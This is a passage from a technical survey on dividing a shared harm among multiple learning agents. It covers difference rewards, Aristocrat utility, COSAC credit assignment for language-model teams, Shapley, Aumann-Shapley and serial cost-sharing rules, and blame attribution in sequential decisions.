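Under full charge, the agent might choose 1 while the others are busy and receive a penalty of 25, then choose 2 while they are quiet and receive a penalty of 16. It would conclude that working more brings a smaller penalty. Under the difference rule with absence as the baseline, every penalty for choosing 2 is higher than every penalty for choosing 1, so the agent can rank them correctly after trying each once.

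David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, working at NASA in the late 1990s, built a theory of reward design around this problem. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they asked how to choose the rewards of many learning agents so that the group does well by a common measure G, without anyone having to model the whole system in detail. In our setting, G could be welfare or the negative of the harm.

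Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define two properties that the rewards should have. A system is "factored", or aligned with the group goal, if for every agent i and any two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in agent i's part,

g_i(a) ≥ g_i(a′) if and only if G(a) ≥ G(a′),

where g_i is the agent's reward. "Learnability" is a ratio of signal to noise. It divides the agent's own effect on its reward by the effect of all the other agents:

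λ_i = ‖∂g_i/∂a_i‖ / ‖∂g_i/∂a_−i‖.

Factoredness is weaker than a correct marginal incentive because it concerns only the ranking of actions. A penalty of half the harm ranks actions as harm does, but an agent that benefits privately from its work would still work too much. If G is welfare and g_i is the agent's whole payoff, the difference rule is factored and gives the correct marginal incentive.

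In the running example, learnability under full charge is 9/(9√2), or about 0.71, because the agent's own activity and that of each of the other two raise its share at the same rate, 9. With absence as the baseline, the rate for each of the others falls to 3, so learnability triples to about 2.12. With n identical agents and the same quadratic harm, learnability improves by a factor of n. A baseline close to the agent's own action improves it further, because the agent's share then hardly depends on the others.

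But a poor baseline may not help. With a default of 6, the other agents' influence is as large as under full charge, but with the opposite sign. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats a shared reward as the special case of subtracting zero, and proves that a best amount to subtract exists. The variance of the learning signal is quadratic in the amount subtracted, so subtracting a fixed amount reduces the variance if that amount is closer to the best one than zero is.

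#### Wonderful Life and Aristocrat utilities

In reward form, the difference rule is G(a) − G(c_i, a_−i). Wolpert and Tumer named this the Wonderful Life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, compare it to two older ideas in economics, Vickrey's road tolls and Groves' mechanism, the latter of which applies the same kind of subtraction to benefits that only the agents know.

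Their Aristocrat utility subtracts an average over everything the agent might have done:

AU_i(a) = G(a) − Σ p_i(a_i′) G(a_i′, a_−i),

where p_i(a_i′) is the probability that the agent chooses a_i′ and the sum covers all its possible actions. Suppose an agent in the running example chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability while the others both choose 1.5. The harm is 16 or 25, with an average of 20.5, so the agent receives 4.5 when it chooses 1 and pays 4.5 when it chooses 2. The difference of 9 is correct, but the average payment is zero. The Aristocrat utility is therefore a good training signal and useless for compensating anybody.

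Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* shows that, under mild approximations, no other utility of this kind is easier to learn from. But computing this utility requires the value of G for each of the agent's possible actions. A version that needs less computation uses the agent's average action as a fixed baseline, which takes one extra evaluation. Here that means subtracting 20.25, the harm at an activity of 1.5, instead of 20.5.

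### The bar experiment

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested these rewards on a version of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors because the bar is dull when empty and unpleasant when full. Six visitors a night would account for only 42 of the 168 agents, so the group does best when six agents go on each of six nights and all the others go on the seventh.

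The agents learned by keeping an estimate of the reward for each night. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards, using the same learning settings for each and averaging over 50 runs:

| Reward | Definition | Group reward in a typical week 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division | The night's value divided by the number of visitors | 3.25 |
| Shared | The value of all seven nights, given to every agent | 6.01 |
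| Difference | The value of all seven nights minus their value if the agent had stayed at home | 13.05 |

Equal division did badly, and its results got worse as the agents learned. An agent on a crowded night earns more by moving to a quieter one, so the agents spread out until every night has about 24 visitors and all seven are overcrowded. Under the difference reward, an agent on the crowded night adds almost nothing by being there, but it would lower the group's total by joining a night that already has six, so it has no reason to move. Having 132 agents on one night is the best available result by the seven-night measure, though it is arguably unfair to those agents.

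The shared reward eventually led to the optimum too. When all nights counted equally, this took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. When only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. Wolpert and colleagues estimated that the difference reward had about 11 times the learnability of the shared reward. The difference reward also required less information, because an agent needed to know only how many others came on its own night.

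Wolpert and Tumer later varied the baseline in a similar game where agents attended between one and six nights a week. The average action worked best, and staying at home came fairly close. Attending every night was a poor baseline when agents attended only one or two, which fits the argument about noise. In Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal was to make the devices' errors cancel. The advantage of the Aristocrat utility grew with the number of agents. With 1,000 agents, it beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty.

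### Measuring harm that did not happen

These experiments used known formulas, so the subtracted term was easy to compute. Without such formulas, somebody has to simulate or estimate what would have happened. Moghaddasi (2026) did both in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a simulated fire that spreads partly at random. The simulator can rerun any moment, so it replays each step without one agent's work on the fire and credits that agent with the burning its work prevented.

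With the same learning algorithm, the average burn score, which measures how long the land burned, was 26.6% under a shared reward, 20.9% under the difference reward, and 24.7% under a simpler reward for working next to the fire. The difference reward produced a lower score than each alternative in all eight paired runs. Unlike the simpler reward, it gave no credit for work that duplicated a teammate's.

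The replay must use the same random events as the original. When Moghaddasi drew the random events independently for the two versions of a step, the variance of the credit became 934 times larger. Nearly half of the measurements then indicated that fighting the fire had made it worse, which is impossible in this simulator.

Replacing replay with a neural network trained to predict the team's results did not work. Agents that learned from its estimates ended at 27.0%, slightly worse than with the shared reward. Four of these networks explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's returns, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. The network is trained on what happened after the action the agent took, not on what would have followed the other nineteen actions at that moment. Predictions that are accurate overall can still have large errors in the difference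 between two of them.

Even the exact replay misses the harm a ground crew does by blocking a water drop. Aircraft cannot drop water next to a crew. The replay removes the crew's work on the fire but keeps the same list of permitted drops, so the crew receives no penalty at that step for a drop it blocked. To penalize this side effect, the replay would have to move the crew away and work out again which drops are permitted.

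### When an agent can influence its own baseline

The proof fails if c_i depends on what agent i does. Suppose the designer sets each agent's baseline to its activity in the previous round. In the running example, an agent that goes from 1.5 to 2.5 is penalized 10 for the extra harm in the first round. Its baseline then becomes 2.5, so it is no longer penalized for the extra harm, but it still gains 8 a round from the extra work. After two rounds, it has gained 16 from the change, which exceeds the penalty of 10.

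More generally, if the others' actions are steady and the agent values the next round δ times as much as this one, an extra unit of activity raises its penalty by ∂H/∂a_i now and lowers its next penalty by an amount it currently values at δ × ∂H/∂a_i. The agent therefore bears only a fraction 1 − δ of its marginal harm. With δ = 0.9 that is a tenth, less than the third it would bear under an equal split among three agents. A firm that expects its fines to depend on past emissions has a similar reason to emit more before the rule starts. A baseline set from other firms' records, or from a period before anyone knew about the rule, avoids the problem.

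The Aristocrat utility has a related difficulty, which Wolpert and Tumer call the self-consistency problem. The utility depends on the agent's own action probabilities, which change once the agent starts to pursue it. The agent is then no longer pursuing the Aristocrat utility for its actual behaviour. Tumer and Agogino suggest using fixed probabilities in the formula.

Many learning algorithms avoid the problem because they treat the baseline as fixed during each update. A policy gradient method adjusts the probability π(a_i) of each action according to how well the action did compared with a baseline b. The baseline's total contribution to the expected update is

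−b × Σ ∇π(a_i) = −b × ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. This works as long as b does not depend on the action the agent has just taken, and b may well depend on earlier ones. Huang's method relies on this result when it draws the default at random from the agent's past actions.

Huang argues that defaults drawn from outside the agent's experience would bias the updates, because the learned estimates for rarely tried actions are poor. But the proof suggests that these poor estimates would only add noise, because an estimate that doesn't depend on the current action doesn't bias the updates. In simulated driving with two to seven controlled cars, Huang's method did better than several standard ones, and a single past action worked better as the default than an average of several.

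### When others respond to an agent's move

The difference rule holds the other agents' actions fixed. If those agents act after agent i and respond to what it does, then a_−i depends on a_i, and so does the subtracted term.

Suppose two robots follow a leader into the corridor, where N robots cause a harm of N², and gain nothing from doing so. If the leader enters, the harm is 9. Removing the leader while holding the followers' actions fixed leaves a harm of 4, so the leader's penalty is 5. But if the leader had waited, neither follower would have entered and there would have been no harm. A leader that gains 6 from entering will therefore enter, even though the group as a whole loses 3.

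Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a bar game to produce this failure. Each leader had two followers that always chose the same night as the leader. With a group reward designed to be as unfavourable as possible, treating leaders and followers as separate agents drove the group towards its worst result. The group reached its best result when each leader and its followers were treated as one unit, and the reward the group would have received without all three was subtracted. With the same grouping, the leader's penalty in the corridor example would be 9 − 0 = 9.

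The designer doesn't have to know in advance who follows whom. In the same experiments, a program regrouped the agents after 500 weeks according to which ones had tended to choose the same nights, and performance jumped to the optimum. In general, the subtraction must reset everything the agent's choice affects, which Wolpert and colleagues call the agent's effect set.

#### COSAC

Teams of language models often work in a fixed order, with each model reading what the earlier ones wrote. An agent's effect set then includes everything that comes after it, and resetting all of that is expensive. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, use expectations instead. Let h_k be the expected harm once agents 1 to k have acted, assuming that the later agents follow their current policies. In terms of harm, agent k's share is

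x_k = h_k − h_k−1.

Agent k's penalty is the change in expected harm that its move causes, including through its effect on what later agents are likely to do. The subtracted term h_k−1 depends only on earlier moves, which agent k cannot alter, so the incentive is correct on average over the later agents' responses.

Their theorem states that h_k−1 is the best term to subtract among all those that depend only on earlier moves. For any such term b, the mean squared share, after averaging over what later agents do, is

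E[(h_k − b)²] = E[(h_k − h_k−1)²] + E[(h_k−1 − b)²].

The cross term is zero because h_k−1 is the average of h_k over the moves agent k might make. The right-hand side therefore has its unique minimum at b = h_k−1. This makes the rule a sequential version of the Aristocrat utility.

If the leader in the corridor enters half the time, the expected harm before it moves is 4.5. It pays 4.5 when it enters and receives 4.5 when it waits, so entering raises its charge by the full 9. The followers pay nothing because their moves were already certain. When the shares are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the actual harm minus the harm expected at the start. Fixed charges that add up to this initial expectation would therefore balance the rule. But the designer would have to observe every move and predict the later ones correctly, which requires far more information than the designer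 has in Holmstrom's theorem.

To estimate the shares, COSAC fits a model in which the group's reward is a sum of one term per agent. It then samples what the later agents would have done after different moves by an agent, and uses the fitted model to score these continuations without running the task again. An agent's credit has a direct part, from its own term, and an indirect part, from its influence on the terms of later agents. The terms of earlier agents cancel. COSAC also updates the agents in the order they act, so when it reaches an agent, the later ones still have the policies that produced the data.

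If the fitted model is exact, the estimate has no bias. An error in the model matters more when it varies with the agent's action or when the action strongly affects later agents. Such errors are a serious limitation for joint harms, which exist because effects do not simply add up. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this limitation with a two-agent game whose reward depended only on whether the two choices had the same parity. The additive model did worse than a shared reward, with a regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) of 0.144 against 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of choices reduced the regret to 0.084. But the number of such terms grows quickly with the size of the interacting groups, and the extra terms slowed learning when there were no interactions.

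In a larger set of artificial games, the advantage of individual credit depended on team size. With two agents, the shared reward did slightly better, with a regret of 0.116 against 0.125 for COSAC. With ten agents, COSAC did better, with 0.102 against 0.125. Leaving out the indirect part made results worse when later agents mostly copied earlier ones, but not when they paid little attention to them.

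The results with language models are less conclusive. Teams of four small models answered ten science questions and were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer. COSAC reduced regret during training by 17% compared with the shared reward. When the reward was instead the fraction of agents with the right answer, the shared-reward teams had a slightly higher final score than the COSAC teams.

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained a team of four models that planned, wrote, reviewed and finished short Python programs. COSAC reduced regret by 61%, but the underlying difference had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051), and one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. Both methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the team benefited mainly by learning faster.

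## Splitting the whole harm among the agents

The charges under the difference rule rarely add up to the harm. Holmstrom proved that no balanced rule can give every agent the right incentive if the designer sees only the total, but designers often see more. A warehouse operator can count the shelves each firm's robots move, and an airport records every landing. Economists have developed several balanced rules that use such records. The main ones are the proportional, Shapley, Aumann-Shapley and serial rules.

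Suppose the three agents in the running example choose activities of 1, 2 and 3, so total activity S is 6 and the harm is 36. At that point harm rises at a rate of 12 whichever agent increases its activity, so with correct marginal incentives the last column would show 12 for every agent.

| Rule | Agents 1, 2 and 3 pay | Each share rises with the agent's own activity at a rate of |
| --- | --- | --- |
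| Equal split | 12, 12, 12 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Proportional, Shapley and Aumann-Shapley | 6, 12, 18 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Serial | 3, 11, 22 | 6, 10, 12 |

### The proportional rule

The proportional rule charges every unit of activity the same price, which is the average harm per unit:

x_i(a) = (a_i / S) × H(a).

With the squared harm, the penalty per unit of activity is S, so agent i's penalty is a_i × S. The designer needs to know only the total harm and the activities, not what the harm would have been at other activity levels. Some systems apply the rule without a designer. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, give the example of a queue that serves data packets in the order they arrive. If the packets arrive at random, each user's share of the total delay is proportional to the number of packets it sends.

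When an agent does a little more, it incurs a penalty of S per unit on the extra activity and also raises the penalty per unit on the a_i units it already had. Its share therefore rises at the rate S + a_i. The extra activity also raises the penalty per unit for the other agents, but the agent ignores that part of the harm. In the running example, each agent stops where 12 − 2a_i = S + a_i, which gives a_i = 2 and a harm of 36. Each agent gains 20 and is penalized 12, leaving 8. Welfare is therefore 24, compared with zero under an equal split and a best possible 27.

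### The Shapley share

The Shapley share is an average over joining orders. Write H(T) for the harm if only the agents in group T worked, each at its actual level. Then

x_i = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ H(T ∪ {i}) − H(T) ],

where the sum covers every group T of other agents. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of T join before agent i.

In an example with activities 1, 2 and 3, agent 1 joins first in two of the six orders and adds 1 to the harm. In one order it joins after agent 2 alone and adds 3² − 2² = 5, and in another it joins after agent 3 alone and adds 4² − 3² = 7. In the other two orders it joins last and adds 6² − 5² = 11. Its average contribution is 36/6 = 6, the same as its share under the proportional rule.

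Expanding the square shows why the two rules agree here. The harm consists of each agent's own square, such as a_1², and a term for each pair, such as 2a_1a_2. A pair's term appears when the second of the two joins, and each of them is second in half the orders, so each is assigned half of it. Agent i's share is a_i² plus a_i times the total activity of the others, which equals a_i × S. Agent i works too much because it bears all of the harm it would cause alone but only half of the harm that arises between it and each other agent.

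With other harms, the two rules differ. If the harm is S³ and two agents choose 1 and 2, the total harm is 27. The proportional rule assigns them penalties of 9 and 18. Agent 1 adds 1 to the harm when it joins first and 19 when it joins last, so its Shapley share is the average, 10, and agent 2's share is the remaining 17.

In a survey of the field, Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, presents the axioms behind the rule, which go back to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. Besides balance, there are three:

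- Symmetry. Two agents that add the same harm to every group pay the same, so it makes no difference whose name comes first on the list.
- Dummy. An agent that never adds any harm pays nothing. A harmless agent therefore has no reason to avoid working alongside harmful ones.
- Additivity. If the harm is delay plus noise, dividing each separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the sum. No agent can lower its bill by arguing about how to group the harms.

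No other rule satisfies all of these. To see why, consider a simple harm that equals 1 when every member of some group R is working and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, agents outside R are assigned none of the harm, and by symmetry and balance, the members of R split it equally. Any harm function is a weighted sum of such simple harms (some weights may be negative), so additivity determines the shares for every harm function.

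None of these axioms requires an agent's share to rise as fast as the harm it adds, so it isn't surprising that the Shapley share fails the first test.

### Aumann-Shapley prices

Imagine that all the activities grow together from zero to their actual levels, always in the same proportions. The Aumann-Shapley rule charges each small step its marginal harm at that moment:

x_i(a) = a_i × ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂a_i (ta) dt,

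where t runs from 0 (nobody works) to 1 (everyone works at the actual level). With the squared harm, the marginal harm along the way is 2tS, and its average is S. The price per unit is again S, so the equilibrium is again at 2. In fact, the rule agrees with the proportional one whenever harm depends only on total activity.

The two rules differ when some activities do more damage than others. Suppose a large robot blocks the corridor as much as two small ones, so that H = (a_1 + 2a_2)². With a_1 = 2 and a_2 = 1, the harm is 16. Under the proportional rule, the harm is split by number of robots, so the penalties are 10.67 and 5.33. The Aumann-Shapley price is 4 for a small robot and 8 for a large one, so each agent's penalty is 8.

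*The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) explains which axioms lead to this pricing method, which Cornell University adopted for its internal telephone bills. Prices must adjust properly when the units of measurement change. Goods that have the same effect on cost, such as red and blue cars, must have the same price. Prices must be additive, as in Shapley's axiom, and no price may be negative if more production always costs more. Any rule that meets these four conditions makes each price a weighted average of marginal costs along the path from zero to the actual levels.

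Adding balance as a fifth condition makes all the weights equal, which gives the Aumann-Shapley prices. Samet and Tauman also dropped balance and required non-negative prices even if costs are known to rise only near the actual production levels. All the weight then falls on the end of the path, and the price is the marginal cost there, up to a constant factor.

At the optimum of the running example, the marginal harm is 9, but the Aumann-Shapley price is 4.5 because it averages the marginal harm over all steps, including the early ones, when the corridor was nearly empty. Setting the price equal to the marginal harm would collect 40.5, twice the harm. Under that price, agents too small to affect it would stop at the right point. The three agents here are large enough to lower the price by working less, so each would stop at 1.2, slightly too early.

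With some harms, Aumann-Shapley prices create a much worse incentive. Suppose each agent runs one kind of vehicle, and encounters between the two kinds cause harm equal to 16a_1a_2/(a_1 + a_2). When both agents choose 1, the harm is 8 and each agent's penalty is 4. If agent 1 increases its activity to 3, the harm rises to 12, but agent 1's penalty falls to 3 and agent 2's rises to 9. This happens because one more vehicle of the first kind causes few new encounters when there are already many, so agent 1's price per unit of activity falls faster than its activity grows. Shapley shares do not have this problem. They split the harm equally here, so agent 1's penalty rises from 4 to 6.

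### The serial rule

Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, proposed a rule that protects small users from large ones. Number the agents from the least active to the most active. First, pretend that everyone is only as active as agent 1, and split the resulting harm equally. Then let all the others rise to agent 2's level, and split the additional harm equally among them. Continue in this way up to the most active agent. In symbols,

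s_k = a_1 + … + a_k−1 + (n − k + 1) a_k,

x_1 = H(s_1)/n, and x_k = x_k−1 + [H(s_k) − H(s_k−1)]/(n − k + 1).

With activities of 1, 2 and 3, the successive totals are 3, 5 and 6, and the harms are 9, 25 and 36. All three agents receive a penalty of 9/3 = 3. Agents 2 and 3 each receive another (25 − 9)/2 = 8, and agent 3 alone receives the last 11. The shares are 3, 11 and 22. If agent 3 increased its activity from 3 to 5, agent 1's share would stay at 3 under this rule, but would rise from 6 to 8 under proportional division.

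Agent k's share rises with its own activity at the rate H′(s_k), which is the marginal harm if everyone more active than agent k cut back to its level. For the most active agent, s_k is the actual total, so its marginal incentive is correct. When harm is convex, the less active agents' marginal penalties are too small. If all the agents are equally active, s_k is the actual total for each of them, so all the marginal incentives are correct.

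In the running example, the agents are alike, so each stops where 12 − 2a_i = 6a_i, which gives the optimal activity of 1.5. The harm is 20.25, each agent pays 6.75 and keeps 9, and welfare is 27. The shares also add up to the harm at every other joint action, unlike those in the fixed-rebate scheme.

This doesn't contradict Holmstrom's theorem, because here the designer can tell which agent raised the harm. Suppose one agent raises its work from 1.5 to 2.5 while the other two stay at 1.5. Harm rises by 10, and the agent gains 8 from the extra work. Under the serial rule, the other two agents' penalties stay at 6.75 each and the agent that worked more bears the full increase of 10. That exceeds its gain, so it chooses not to do the extra work. Under the proportional rule, its penalty rises by only 7 and the other two bear the remaining 3 in total, so it does the extra work.

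Moulin and Shenker also proved that, when costs are convex, the serial rule is the only smooth cost-sharing rule that has a unique equilibrium for every set of preferences the agents might have. This result distinguishes the serial rule by how agents behave under it, whereas the axioms for the Shapley share concern only how the shares depend on the harm function.

The rule has two practical drawbacks. The designer has to know the harm at n different levels of total activity, most of which never occurred. The activities also have to be measured in a common unit, because the rule ranks the agents by the size of their activities. If one firm counts flights and another counts tonnes, the ranking depends on the units. In *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, Koster (1998) studies an extension of the rule to agents that use different services, in which changing the units does not affect the shares.

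### Which axioms conflict

It would be convenient to have one rule with all of these good properties. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, show that there isn't one. They consider rules that satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom, and add four more conditions:

1. An agent that does more never pays less.
2. A change of units does not affect the shares.
3. There is a cap on each agent's share when only total activity matters.
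4. Every unit has the same price, the average cost, when only total activity matters.

| Rule | 1. More activity, no lower share | 2. Units don't matter | 3. Cap on shares | 4. Same price per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Serial | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Aumann-Shapley | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Each of the three rules satisfies two of the conditions, and no other combination of them is compatible with additivity and the dummy axiom. (The first row actually covers a family of rules, since one could also give some joining orders more weight than others. The Shapley share is the member of the family that weights them equally.)

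For side effects, the first condition matters most, because a rule that violates it can reward an agent for causing more harm. The second matters if agents choose how to report their activity, because without it a firm might gain by counting pallets instead of boxes. The cap protects a small agent from a reckless neighbour, but it also makes the small agent less careful. The fourth condition is mainly about fairness, and in the running example it produces a price of S when the marginal harm is 2S.

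### Balance and correct incentives together

Moulin (2010), in *An efficient and almost budget balanced cost sharing method*, shows that, for n agents and a convex cost of their total activity, efficient equilibria and balance are compatible if and only if the cost is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less. The squared harm has degree 2, so three agents are enough. If j and k are the agents other than i, the shares are

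x_i = a_i² + 2a_i(a_j + a_k) − 2a_j a_k.

The share rises with a_i at the rate 2S, the marginal harm. The three shares add up to exactly S² because the products partly cancel. At the optimum each agent's share is 6.75, as under the serial rule.

The last term is negative, so an agent that does nothing receives money. If two agents work at 1.5 and the third is idle, the harm is 9, the two workers pay 6.75 each, and the idle agent receives 4.5. Firms would surely object, and people with no robots would have a reason to sign up just to collect the payment. With two agents and the squared harm, no such rule exists, because the harm contains the product 2a_1a_2, which cannot be canceled by the sum of a term that depends only on a_1 and a term that depends only on a_2.

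For harms that are not polynomials of low enough degree, Moulin accepts a small imbalance. When the harm is a power of total activity, the imbalance becomes negligible relative to welfare as the number of agents grows.

### Agents of unequal size

The serial rule reached the optimum in the running example because the three agents were identical. A second example keeps the squared harm but has two different agents. Agent 1 gains 6a_1 − a_1², and agent 2 gains 12a_2 − a_2². At the optimum, agent 1 stays idle and agent 2 chooses 3. With agent 2 at 3, agent 1's first bit of work would gain 6 per unit but also add 6 per unit of harm.

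| Rule | Activities | Harm | Agents 1 and 2 pay | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimum | 0, 3 | 9 | – | 18 |
| Proportional (also Shapley and Aumann-Shapley) | 0.8, 2.8 | 12.96 | 2.88, 10.08 | 16.96 |
| Serial | 1, 2.5 | 12.25 | 2, 10.25 | 16.5 |
| Equal split | 0.75, 3.75 | 20.25 | 10.13, 10.13 | 14.63 |

Here the proportional rule does slightly better than the serial rule. Under the serial rule, agent 1's share is H(2a_1)/2 = 2a_1², which does not depend on agent 2. Agent 1 works until 6 − 2a_1 = 4a_1, so it chooses a_1 = 1. At that level, its penalty rises at a rate of 4 while total harm rises at a rate of 7. Agent 2's marginal penalty equals the marginal harm, so it cuts back to 2.5. The serial rule attracts small agents because it protects them from the harm others add, but that protection also lets them ignore how crowded the corridor already is.

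Neither rule is best in both examples, so a designer who doesn't know the agents' benefits might prefer to compare worst cases. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden did this for the squared harm. They looked for the benefit functions that minimize the ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best possible welfare, considering only functions where an agent's benefit never falls as its activity grows and each further unit of activity adds no more than the one before. They also tested mixtures that apply the serial rule to a fraction θ of the harm and the proportional rule to the rest.

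| Agents | Proportional | Serial | Best mixture | θ in the best mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.623 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.469 | 0.481 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.093 | 0.354 | 0.358 | 0.74 |

The proportional rule has the better guarantee for two or three agents, and the serial rule has the better one for four or more. With n agents, the proportional rule guarantees 4/(n + 3) of the best possible welfare, a fraction that falls toward zero fairly quickly as n grows.

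The two rules lose welfare in different ways. Both do worst when each agent's benefit is proportional to its activity, so that the most productive agent should do all the work. Under the serial rule, total activity is then optimal, but less productive agents do part of it. In the worst case for two agents, an agent that gains half as much per unit as the other does a quarter of the work. Under the proportional rule, total activity is also too high. In the worst case for 40 agents, it is nearly twice the optimum, because 39 agents that are almost as productive as the best one are active too.

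These guarantees hold even for the worst possible benefits, and typical results may be much better. In the two examples above, both rules achieved at least 88 per cent of the best welfare.

### Rewarding agents that become less harmful

An agent can also reduce harm without working less. A firm might fit its robots with better sensors, so that the same activity causes less delay. Young asks whether such an agent could end up with a larger penalty than before.

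A method that engineers use to divide the cost of reservoirs can lower one party's share when the total cost rises. It first charges each purpose of the dam, such as power or flood control, the cost that purpose adds when it joins last. It then divides the remaining cost in proportion to how far each purpose's first charge falls below the cost of a separate dam. Young applied the method to slightly altered figures from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency that builds dams. When the cost of the full project rose by $3 million, navigation and flood control paid more, but the bill for power fell by $169,000. Another well-known method, the nucleolus, makes the group that benefits least from cooperating as well off as possible. When the cost of a shared Swedish water system rose by 4 million crowns, this method lowered the bill for one group of municipalities by 0.49 million. A manager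 who can influence costs has little reason to prevent an overrun that lowers their own bill.

Young calls a rule strongly monotonic if, whenever agent i adds no more harm to any group under one harm function than under another, its share of the penalty is no larger under the first than under the second. This must hold however the other agents' contributions differ between the two functions.

The proportional rule fails this condition. Suppose two agents with equal activity cause separate harms of 10 each, so each receives a penalty of 10. Agent 1 then cuts its harm to 5 by fitting better brakes, while agent 2 neglects maintenance and causes 21. The total is now 26 and each receives a penalty of 13, so agent 1's penalty rises by 3 even though it halved its harm. The Shapley penalties would be 5 and 21.

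The Shapley share is strongly monotonic because it averages the harms that an agent adds, and the average can't rise if none of them do. Young proved the harder converse, that no other balanced and symmetric rule has this property. *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) gives the matching result for prices per unit. If an activity's marginal cost falls at every level of production, its price should not rise, and the Aumann-Shapley rule is the only symmetric and balanced rule that always meets this condition. Neither result assumes additivity, which strengthens the case for both rules because additivity is convenient for accounting but has little to do with incentives.

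Even under a strongly monotonic rule, an agent may not receive the full benefit of its improvement. Under the Shapley rule, an agent that removes 10 units of harm it would have caused alone lowers its own penalty by 10. If the 10 units arise only between it and one neighbour, as in a collision, each agent's penalty falls by 5. The agent therefore receives only half of the group's benefit from avoiding the collision, and the improvement would not be worthwhile for the agent if it meant losing 7 units of reward.

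Strong monotonicity also applies only when the harm function changes and activities stay fixed. In the example with encounters between vehicles, agent 1 received a smaller penalty after tripling its activity, even though the Aumann-Shapley rule is strongly monotonic.

Young also found a conflict with voluntary participation. Towns planning a joint water system will expect no group of them to pay more than it would on its own. With five or more participants, no rule can both guarantee this whenever it is possible and ensure that a rise in one group's cost never lowers the bill of any of its members. When costs are concave, the Shapley share satisfies both conditions. For a convex harm like the one in the running example, no balanced rule can meet the first condition. The three agents would cause 2.25 each if they worked separately at the optimal level, but together they cause 20.25, so a balanced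 rule must charge at least one of them more than 2.25.

### Blame in sequential decisions

So far each agent has made a single choice. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider teams that make many decisions in a row, where each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its action in every situation. They measure the team's shortfall, the difference between the best expected result the team could have achieved and the expected result of its policies. For each group of agents, they also calculate how much the group could have improved the result by changing its own policies while the other agents kept theirs. Each agent's blame is a non-negative score.

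Several of their conditions correspond to ones described above. "Efficiency" is balance, meaning that total blame equals the shortfall, while "validity" requires only that total blame never exceed the shortfall. "Invariance" corresponds to the dummy axiom, and "contribution monotonicity" to Young's strong monotonicity. They add "performance monotonicity", which requires that an agent's blame not rise if it switches to a policy that gives the team an equal or better result while the other agents keep their policies. This is weaker than a correct marginal incentive, which would also determine how much the blame should fall.

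Even so, the Shapley share fails it. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example with two agents that each choose action 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Any other pair of actions earns 0.9.

At first both agents choose 0, so the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have removed the shortfall alone by choosing 2, and each receives a blame of 1. Now agent 1 switches to action 1. The team earns 0.9, so the shortfall drops to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, because all its actions give 0.9. Agent 1 therefore receives all the blame, and its blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result.

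This is compatible with Young's theorem because agent 1's switch also changed what agent 2 could have done. Before the switch, agent 1 could have improved the result by 2 if it corrected its policy first and by 0 if agent 2 had already corrected its own, for an average of 1. After the switch, both contributions are 1.1. The second has risen from 0, so strong monotonicity no longer limits agent 1's blame.

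The same example proves that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together, so a designer has to give up at least one. The options compare as follows.

| Method | Total blame never exceeds the shortfall | Total blame equals the shortfall | A better policy never raises the agent's own blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal contribution | No | No | Yes |
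| Shapley | Yes | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | No |
| Average participation | Yes | Only a weaker version | Only a weaker version |

The marginal contribution method assigns an agent blame for the improvement it could have made by itself. It is the difference rule with the agent's best available policy as the baseline, and it meets the performance condition because the agent's own policy does not affect that baseline. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley share but gives equal weight to every group instead of every joining order.

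Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation. This method goes through all 2^n − 1 non-empty groups and splits the improvement each group could have made equally among those of its members that can make a difference in at least one group. It then averages over the groups. In the two-agent example, agent 1's blame starts at 1, as before. After the switch it is (1.1 + 0 + 1.1)/3, or about 0.73, so this time the better choice lowers its blame. But the method leaves about a third of the shortfall of 1.1 unassigned, and it guarantees performance monotonicity only when the switch does not change which agents can make a difference.

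#### The experiments
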